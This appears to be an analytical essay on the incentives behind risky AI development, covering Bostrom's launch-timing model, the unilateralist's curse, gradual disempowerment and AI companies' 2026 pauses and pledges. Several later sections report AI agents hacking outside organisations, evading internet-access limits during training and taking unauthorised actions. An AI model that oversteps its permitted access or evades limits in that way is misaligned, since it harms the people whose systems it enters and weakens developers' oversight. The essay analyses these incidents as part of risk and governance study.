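The waits in the table may be too short. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population in a year. Most people now alive are decades from death, so fewer would die during a short delay than his model predicts. With a yearly chance of 0.8 per cent, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The right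 answer would be somewhat shorter, because people would get older while they waited.

He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

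A developer who follows this reasoning need not be making a mistake, and someone of the same age and health may want the same gamble. The conflict is with people whose age or health differs. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life. Someone with 5 years left could accept a risk of up to 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25 per cent. Bostrom agrees that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

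The gamble goes even further against the interests of future people. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. In an extinction, a selfish person would lose only the rest of their own life, which was going to end soon anyway. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of catastrophe, since making AI safer could also persuade such people to deploy it.

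Surgery also differs from superintelligence in that the patient agrees to it. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. When he changes his model so that extra years gradually lose value, the optimal waits are somewhat longer.

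Bostrom's argument has at least reached people who build AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). Clark was reporting Bostrom's view, so the heading is not good evidence of Clark's own.

### The least worried developer goes first

Developers can launch a dangerous system even if they aren't selfish, impatient or too optimistic on average, because one developer's mistake is enough. Suppose five developers each examine a system that is too dangerous to launch, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 67 per cent. With ten developers, it would be 89 per cent.

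*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem arises even when everyone involved wants only the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will go ahead more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else valued the item less.

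The same thing can happen with estimates of risk. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five developers estimate that chance at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent. Their average is correct, but if each would refuse any risk above 4.8 per cent, four hold back and the one with the lowest estimate launches the system. Yudkowsky and Soares described a similar selection among founders, in which the people most worried about AI in 2015 mostly did not start AI companies.

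A careful developer could correct for this by asking why nobody else had launched. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer's judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. A developer that judges the system safe should think it 80 per cent likely to be safe. But if the other four have studied equally good evidence and judged it dangerous, that chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. A developer that ignores their caution is making an error that it could reduce without changing its goals.

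Real developers rarely have such clear evidence about one another. A rival may be holding back because its system isn't ready or it has run out of money. Developers' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since they use many of the same tests and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistake together, the chance of a dangerous launch would be 20 per cent rather than 67 per cent.

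Acting alone can also be good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that it usually has been. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues, whose principle of conformity would have people defer more to the group's judgement, concede that history does not clearly support that principle. But history contains few cases in which one person's mistake could have killed everyone, and none in which it did.

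### What company leaders say about the odds

AI company leaders' public estimates of the risk of catastrophe are not obviously lower than other experts' estimates, though we might expect them to be if the companies selected leaders for optimism. In March 2025, Growiec and Prettner reported that Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had given estimates of roughly 10 to 25 per cent in interviews. The table compares two leaders' statements with a survey of researchers and a public forecast.

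| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Humanity dying out within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Median of 2,778 AI researchers | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Human extinction or disempowerment |
| Metaculus users, February 2025 | About 8% | AI causing extinction, or something close to it, by 2100 |

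These estimates are hard to compare precisely because they describe different events over different periods. For example, something could go "quite catastrophically wrong" without killing everyone. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that the leaders go ahead because they have never considered the danger.

It is less clear how much risk the leaders would accept. If Amodei's company alone decided whether to take a 25 per cent risk, and he counted losing everything as a loss of 100, he would need to value success at 33 or more to justify the gamble. At 10 per cent, he would need to value it at only 11. But if he thought a rival would create a 24 per cent risk even if his company stayed out, his company would add only one percentage point, and he would need to value success at only 1.3. The same public estimate could therefore come from someone who hopes for an enormous benefit,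 someone who feels trapped in a race, or someone who doesn't take the number very seriously.

Developers also risk little by giving an estimate of the chance of catastrophe in an interview. A high estimate might be honest, but it might also impress investors with how powerful the technology will be, or help the company win support for rules that suit it.

### Is this only ordinary disagreement?

Barnett attributed all this to ordinary disagreement over facts and values, arguing that people who build AI either think a catastrophe is less likely than their critics do or care more about the benefits.

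Disagreement over the facts explains why some people keep developing AI. Growiec and Prettner list Yann LeCun's estimate of the chance of AI doom as 0 per cent, and someone who believes that has no reason to stop. But leaders whose estimates are as high as the median researcher's must have another reason to continue, such as the size of the benefit or the belief that somebody else would build it anyway.

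People with different values can each act on them when their choices affect nobody else. For example, one patient can choose surgery while another with the same disease refuses it. But nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, so a developer with unusual values would be choosing the risk for people who do not share them. This fits the conflict model even if the developer is entirely unselfish and right about the odds.

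Barnett replied that the unilateralist's curse mainly matters when a project is harmful. If the project is good, in Barnett's view, it helps that one supporter is enough, and giving others a veto could block progress. The example with five developers shows how much depends on whether one supporter is enough or others have a veto. Suppose now that each developer also has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

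| Who has to judge the system safe | Chance that a dangerous system launches | Chance that a safe system is held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

Barnett is right that vetoes can hold back safe systems. Requiring all five developers to agree blocks a safe system as often as allowing any one of them to launch releases a dangerous one. But suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Then allowing any one developer to launch it is better than requiring a majority only if holding back a safe system is nearly 11 times as bad as launching a dangerous one.

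Even on Bostrom's assumption that a safe launch would give everyone centuries of life, a ten-year delay is much less harmful than a dangerous launch. About 8 to 10 per cent of the people alive today would die during the delay, whereas a dangerous launch would kill all of them. With those losses, requiring a majority works about as well as requiring unanimity, and letting any one developer decide causes more than ten times as much expected harm as either rule.

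## When no single person chooses the risk

The argument that extinction must be an error assumes that the developer is a single principal who would also die. In practice, an engineer skips a slow test, a manager brings a launch date forward, an investor makes the next funding round depend on that date, a customer gives the system access to their accounts, and an official postpones a new rule until next year. Perhaps none of them ever decides whether to risk a catastrophe, even though one would kill them all.

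### A thousand small decisions

Suppose a thousand people each decide whether to do something that gains them 0.05 but adds a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each of the thousand would lose 100. On average, each person loses 0.01 from their own decision to go ahead, a fifth of what they gain, so they all go ahead. The chance that none of the thousand decisions causes a catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5 per cent. Together they have created a 9.5 per cent risk, from which each of them loses about 9.5 on average, or 190 times what they gained.

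Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Even if they all knew these figures, they would still go ahead, because doing so leaves each of them about 0.04 better off whatever the others do. Each of them also faces the full loss of their own life, but they would hold back only if they valued that life at more than about 500 instead of 100. If each person also counted the other 999 people's losses, the expected loss from one decision would rise to 10, and everyone would stop. As on the shared pasture, they would all gain from a rule that bound everybody.

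The result depends on how the decisions combine. If a catastrophe required all thousand people to go ahead, any one of them could prevent it. Someone who expected the others to go ahead would then face the whole 9.5 per cent risk by joining them, and nobody would accept that for a gain of 0.05. At the other extreme, an employee who is sure that a colleague would approve the launch anyway adds almost no risk by approving it, so even a tiny gain is enough to make approval worthwhile for them.

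### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought that blaming whoever was at the top, or the whole organisation, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused, and whether they had acted knowingly and freely.

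The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes the findings of the official commission, which traced the explosion to a series of identifiable mistakes. The companies and their employees had taken risky shortcuts, and neither senior managers nor government regulators had properly overseen them. People took these shortcuts even though the crew shared the danger, but the workers who died were not necessarily the ones who had taken them.

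Thompson says that people who act among many others are less likely to recognize any responsibility of their own, and others are less likely to hold them to it. Even after investigators have blamed everyone they fairly can, the harm may be far larger than all the individual faults combined.

A common excuse in organisations is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuses one person, it also excuses everyone who might have taken their place, so nobody would be responsible. He would therefore count an action as a cause if, with nobody else ready to do the same, the outcome would have depended on it.

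Thompson's argument is a good answer to someone who wants to avoid blame, but it doesn't change what refusing would achieve. An engineer who is certain of being replaced, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares described, could accept it and still see that resigning would save nobody. Blame will affect the decision if the engineer cares about having no part in the harm or expects a penalty, though nobody would be left to impose a penalty after an extinction.

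### Diffusion of responsibility and willful indifference

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable. Russell is the computer scientist who made the Midas argument. They first ask whether one group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology. If so, they ask what that group expected and intended. Two of their six types are deliberate attacks, by criminals and by states. The table gives the other four, with the explanation that seems to fit each best.

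| Type | Who created the technology | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many people, none of them mainly accountable | Conflict among the choosers |
| Bigger than expected | One group, which expected little effect on society | Error |
| Worse than expected | One group, which expected a large effect but no serious danger | Proxy failure or another error |
| Willful indifference | One group, which expected harm and accepted it as a side effect | Externality |

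Critch and Russell's real example of diffusion of responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. They also tell a fictional story about a "production web", in which companies let software take over more and more of their management because those that keep humans in charge can't match their rivals' prices. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people depend on, although no single company chose this outcome.

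The story also includes a proxy failure. The software learned its objectives by imitating business leaders, and ended up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The companies' board members cannot tell whether it is still serving people, and they would die with everyone else.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise describe "systemic" risks that no single actor intends, with responsibility spread so widely that the usual ways of holding people accountable fail. They expect most real cases to combine these risks with misuse or misaligned systems.

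To illustrate willful indifference, Critch and Russell imagine a company, X-corp, whose automated testing system learns to attract users by making them create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it "never seems to be a convenient time" to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can interpret the testing system.

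X-corp's users suffer while its owners profit, so the harm is an ordinary externality. But something similar could happen at a company whose product endangered its own staff, if employees who complained might miss out on a promotion. Critch and Russell's classification treats a company as one group, yet a company can be indifferent to a danger that worries most of the people in it.

They compare the regulation they want with food safety. A person can't detect a little lead in one meal, but many such meals can damage the mind, so regulators test food and set standards. Similarly, they think some institution will need to monitor the combined effects of many companies' algorithms, because a single company may be unable to see them.

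### The $100 lawyer

Customers add to the risk too. In her AI Impacts article, Grace imagines someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. This person believes that the AI lawyer has bad goals of its own, and that moving money to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity. They care about that, but not enough to pay $9,900 more for the tiny difference one purchase would make.

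Suppose each purchase adds a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting disempowerment, and that this would be as bad for the customer as dying. At the $10 million that US regulators assign to a life, the added risk costs the customer one cent. Even someone who cared about strangers as much as themselves would have to count the losses of nearly a million people before the human lawyer was worth the money. But if 100 million people made the same choice, they would together create a 9.5 per cent risk, which would cost each of them about $950,000.

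Many customers could not afford a human lawyer, so refusing the AI would leave them without a lawyer. Unlike a customer, the company that sells the AI lawyer makes one decision for everyone when it releases the product. If it had no competitors, it would be choosing the whole 9.5 per cent risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how choices like this could lead humanity to lose control over the future without any AI system rebelling. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. People steer them deliberately as voters and consumers, and less obviously through the work they do. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

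If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly every job, a firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that did not. As wages disappeared, most people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do now. If machines also did the policing, there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even as it destroyed the people who believed it.

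A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could support people who had lost their wages, but they would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profited from automation could also use the money to lobby against limits on it. The economy might grow quickly throughout, making people richer while they lost influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would eventually outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to get even the basics.

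According to Kulveit and colleagues, this could happen even if each AI system followed its instructions. Giving every developer perfect control of its own system would therefore not be enough to prevent it. They suggest limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on its revenue and better democratic institutions, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Any restriction that costs companies and countries a lot of money also gives them a strong reason to evade it.

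The main objection is that powerful people would notice and stop it. In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that people who own capital would still receive an income after wages disappeared, and could have AI systems invest it for them. He thinks only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and countries. Truthful AI systems would warn these people that they were about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. They would also have time to respond, because the process is gradual. Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI might be good if the AI were well aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

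He concludes that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group in power. Misaligned AI would be a proxy failure, while rule by a small group would be an externality for everyone outside it. He guesses that a future where technical alignment is solved but everybody still loses control is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

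Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to replace leaders who resist it. Davidson tried to build the strongest version of their case and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several parts of the world, and hundreds of others adapt their models. Slightly misaligned AI gives its users a competitive advantage, and most people come to prefer systems that play down the danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many people would have to cooperate. A few dozen people who could watch one another might manage to cooperate, but it would be much harder for hundreds of competing firms and their customers.

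In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. People act on their expectations, as when bank customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money and may make it fail. Jedlička argues that expecting powerful AI could likewise set off major social conflicts, which might divert or reverse its adoption long before people lost control.

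Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect surveillance and the growing wealth of AI companies to weaken it. Jedlička has good historical reason to expect opposition, but history is weaker evidence about whether it would come in time. Opposition also depends on many individual decisions, and each person who joins a protest bears the full burden of going but changes the outcome only slightly.

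### Company targets as proxies

Someone sets the rewards inside a company. Suppose the thousand people work for one developer, and the 0.05 that each gains is a bonus for meeting a launch date. The owner wants to be rich and stay alive, but rewards staff for launching on time and bringing in revenue. Both targets are proxies for what the owner wants, but neither includes staying alive.

If the owner gains 5 when all goes well and loses 100 in a catastrophe, a 9.5 per cent risk leaves the owner about 5 worse off on average. The owner would have refused this risk if it had been a single choice. Instead, a thousand employees each pursued the bonus and gave up a little safety, much as the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives up whatever its target omits. This is a proxy failure by the organisation, and it can happen even if nobody has given the AI system a bad target.

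A company's targets and its software's targets can also be the same. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, governments use a company's software to settle disputes, and the software learns to increase engagement "as a proxy for good performance". It keeps individual officials happy but makes their treaties so complicated that the governments can't manage without it, and trade between them slowly declines. If the company judged its own staff by engagement too, it would see only success. In a similar story about an email assistant, the creators measure how much people use the product, and eventually wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email.

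An owner can correct this kind of failure without a new law or treaty. In the example, cutting the bonus from 0.05 to less than about 0.009 would give every employee a reason to hold back. The owner could also pay people for finding faults, or let any of them stop a launch. But an owner who stood to gain 50 would accept any risk up to 33 per cent, so the original bonus would produce what that owner wanted. The expected loss would then be an externality, because the employees and the public would still bear most of it.

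### Putting one person in charge

A chief executive or board can consider all thousand decisions together. The expected loss in the table is what the decision-maker personally loses, on average, because of the decisions they control, assuming everyone else goes ahead.

| Decision-maker | Decisions controlled | Gain | Expected loss | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Yes |
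| Chief executive with a modest stake | 1,000 | 5 | 9.5 | No |
| Founder with a large stake | 1,000 | 50 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Chief executive of one company among several | 300 | 5 | 2.8 | Yes |

Centralising the decisions makes the company more careful only if it doesn't also centralise the gains. The founder's gain of 50 is a thousand times the employee's 0.05, so the founder has the same reason to go ahead as each employee did. The executive with a modest stake stops because they face the whole risk but receive only a tenth of the founder's gain.

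That executive also has to know the total risk, so somebody would have to add up a thousand separate reports that each show a risk of 0.01 per cent. Thompson recommends appointing particular people in advance to watch for weaknesses in how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they failed to do so, it would be clear whom to blame. He would not excuse an executive for not knowing about a particular shortcut if the pressure to finish quickly had made shortcuts likely.

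These overseers would have to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best have often learned about it from friends inside. Thompson also criticises the 9/11 Commission for blaming a general "failure of imagination" and declining to judge individual officials. He argues that nobody could tell which jobs to redesign without knowing who had failed to do what.

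A chief executive has authority over only one company. The last executive in the table controls only 300 of the decisions, and the other 700 would create a 6.8 per cent risk anyway. The executive therefore counts only the 2.8 percentage points that those 300 decisions add and goes ahead, as a company in a race might. A government could impose limits on all the companies at once, but its regulators would need to be independent too. Thompson warns that officials are less likely to be independent if they hope for a job in the industry they regulate.

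## What developers' conduct shows about their incentives

AI companies have now had several warnings short of a catastrophe, and different incentives should lead them to respond differently:

| Developer's position | Would it stop on its own? | Would it ask for limits on everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| It feels the whole danger and thinks it too large | Yes | Perhaps, but it would stop without them |
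| It is caught in a race | No, or only briefly | Yes, if they also bound its rivals |
| Most of the cost falls on other people | No | No, unless they hurt its rivals more |
| It thinks the danger is small | No | No |

A developer might also build faster because it fears a catastrophe intensely and thinks its rivals are more dangerous. Tan's "saviour premium" describes this case, so continuing to build does not prove that a developer is indifferent to the risk. Asking for limits also proves little unless the company gives something up by asking. For example, a shop that never opens on Sundays gives up nothing by supporting a ban on Sunday trading.

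### Whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere

AI executives are not the first people to work on something they thought might kill everyone, including themselves. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to study the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere.

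Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb research based in Chicago. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made unless Oppenheimer's team firmly concluded that they could not explode the air or the sea. He thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Three years later the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of such an explosion had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower.

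Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's figures, rejected this account. He wrote in 1976 that ignition had never been a matter of probability, because it was impossible. Robert Serber, another member of the group, remembered that Bethe quickly ruled out the idea. Serber said it kept coming back only because Compton had talked about it and it had got into a document sent to Washington. In a 1946 report, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the air would always lose heat by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

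It is also unclear who could have stopped the project. Buck's account makes the decision sound like Compton's, but Compton did not run the whole programme. Nobody asked the public, which didn't know the bomb existed.

Suppose Compton's number was real. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. For Compton himself, the same chance of dying equals a loss of about $30 at the value US regulators now put on a life. Hardly anyone would give up a weapon that might win a world war to avoid a $30 loss, so the limit makes sense only if he was counting other people's lives. He doesn't argue in either account that Germany might burn the atmosphere anyway, which would have meant that his own project added little risk.

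The story gives some support to the idea that people who share a danger will stop on their own. But the physicists could calculate the risk and found that they could continue, so nobody had to give up the bomb. Dario Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI, at least 10 per cent, is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, though it also covers outcomes short of extinction. No calculation could settle the question for AI as Bethe's did for the bomb.

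### Barnett's test

Barnett argued that companies trapped in a race would lobby for joint limits while still building as fast as they could. He took AI companies' silence on such limits in May 2025 as a sign that they did not collectively want much slower progress.

In early June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which eventually had more than 1,200 signatures. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the letter and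 that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and his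 co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The companies kept building new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. According to Mowshowitz's weekly survey of AI news (*AI #195*), by 19 November Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had two new models.

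This is very close to how Barnett said a trapped company would behave, so the silence he observed in 2025 no longer counts against the race explanation. The kind of race is harder to determine. It could be a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios calls it, but the letter's signatories could equally be in a coordination game, in which each would keep any agreement that the others kept. Only their behaviour under an actual agreement would show which it is.

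Barnett's larger argument, that beliefs rather than a trap explain the speed of AI development, has held up better, because Amodei's beliefs did change. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, as someone with a knowledge problem would on learning more. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. According to the earlier forum reply to Barnett, AI leaders would want about that much time if they had no rivals.

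Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter that one's employer helped to write. Singh also reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the safety researcher Joe Benton had left two weeks before, saying that companies were underinvesting in safety. Both gave up jobs at one of the most valuable companies in the industry, which suggests that some individuals stop when they feel the danger. However, Anthropic could replace them and carry on.

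### Fourteen days alone, ninety together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is particularly worried about AI systems that build their own successors with no human involvement. Anthropic will therefore, on its own, wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a similar wait at every leading company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency lengthen it.

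Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time the shorter wait would add. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. On the same assumptions, the legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. This joint version therefore comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, while the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted falls far short of it.

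A company that thought its survival required a 60-day wait, and that waiting would help even if its rivals didn't wait, would wait 60 days regardless. A company in a race would wait only as long as it could without falling too far behind. The gap between 14 days and 60 is therefore good evidence of competitive pressure, if Amodei's proposal is sincere. But a company might also propose the same numbers to slow its rivals, or to look responsible by supporting a law it did not expect to pass.

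Häggström thinks the comparison with rivals is irrelevant, because anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Had he been advising Compton, the two would have agreed. But Amodei does not accept that Anthropic is on track to destroy the world. He rejects comparing AI development to a dice roll with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build AI. Anthropic's founders believed that the total risk would be lower with the company than without it.

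Safety practices could spread from one company to another through recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. If his account is right, someone at Anthropic who feared for their own life would have a reason to stay, but if it's wrong, the same fear would lead them to make things worse. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the fact that the person stayed.

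Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a racing argument, but the other two reasons would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if everyone took part. If he would not, rivalry explains only part of why Anthropic continues. Mowshowitz also sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that AI could not be built safely, or why Anthropic would then stop.

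### Pauses without an agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes held back without waiting for anyone else. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which models practise tasks for rewards) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a much broader pause on training and testing its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

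On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous to the public, but it is also a bad product, so even a company that cared only about its customers would have had a reason to hold it back. The decision fits the proxy-failure explanation well, since the system was not doing what its developer wanted and the developer stopped to fix it. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a system that satisfied its customers but endangered other people.

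Anthropic's summer pause is similar. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic gave up training time and product work, so it did more than express concern. But the people whose systems Claude had entered could complain or sue, and customers could leave, so the company had ordinary business reasons to act. Axios also reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping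 altogether.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is more interesting, because he said no particular incident had caused it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a new model, from November to January, and may postpone it again if its safety work is not ready. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would halve a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival.

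The delay is smaller when compared with the speed of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes about 26 weeks. One six-week delay would raise that to 32 weeks, losing less than a quarter of the time saved.

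This delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will give up some of its advantage before anything has gone wrong. It doesn't fit a company that expects all the harm to fall on others and cares only about itself. It fits both a company that fears for itself and one that would do more if its rivals joined in. But Anthropic also wanted the time to improve its security, and self-interest alone could explain that part of the delay, since a developer whose model is stolen may have given a rival a valuable product for nothing.

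### Conduct that points the other way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models, once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A developer that took the whole danger into account would pause in that situation. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

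The race explanation predicts the new condition, because it holds that a company can be careful when it's well ahead but not when a rival is close. A developer whose own systems were the main danger to its staff would want the opposite, because a rival's progress does not make those systems safer. But an ordinary profit-seeking company would have made the same change, since a pause costs it most when customers can easily go elsewhere. Whichever motive was at work, the company's costly promise lasted only until it might have had to keep it, which is evidence against relying only on developers' own exposure to the harm.

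Mark Zuckerberg has been less willing to ask for limits. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He may think the danger is small, or that each company can manage its own. He may also be happy for other people to carry the risk. A company that is behind also has a reason to oppose a joint slowdown, which could keep each company in its current position. His words are consistent with all of these explanations, and the delay of Muse, like the halting of GPT-6.1, could be quality control.

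Musk's support was also weaker than it sounded. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do nothing about an accident inside a laboratory, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.

Google took even longer to share a warning. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May, but that Google revealed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A developer that wanted the whole industry to be careful would have had good reason to tell its rivals at once. The delay makes more sense if Google expected to bear the embarrassment while others got most of the benefit.

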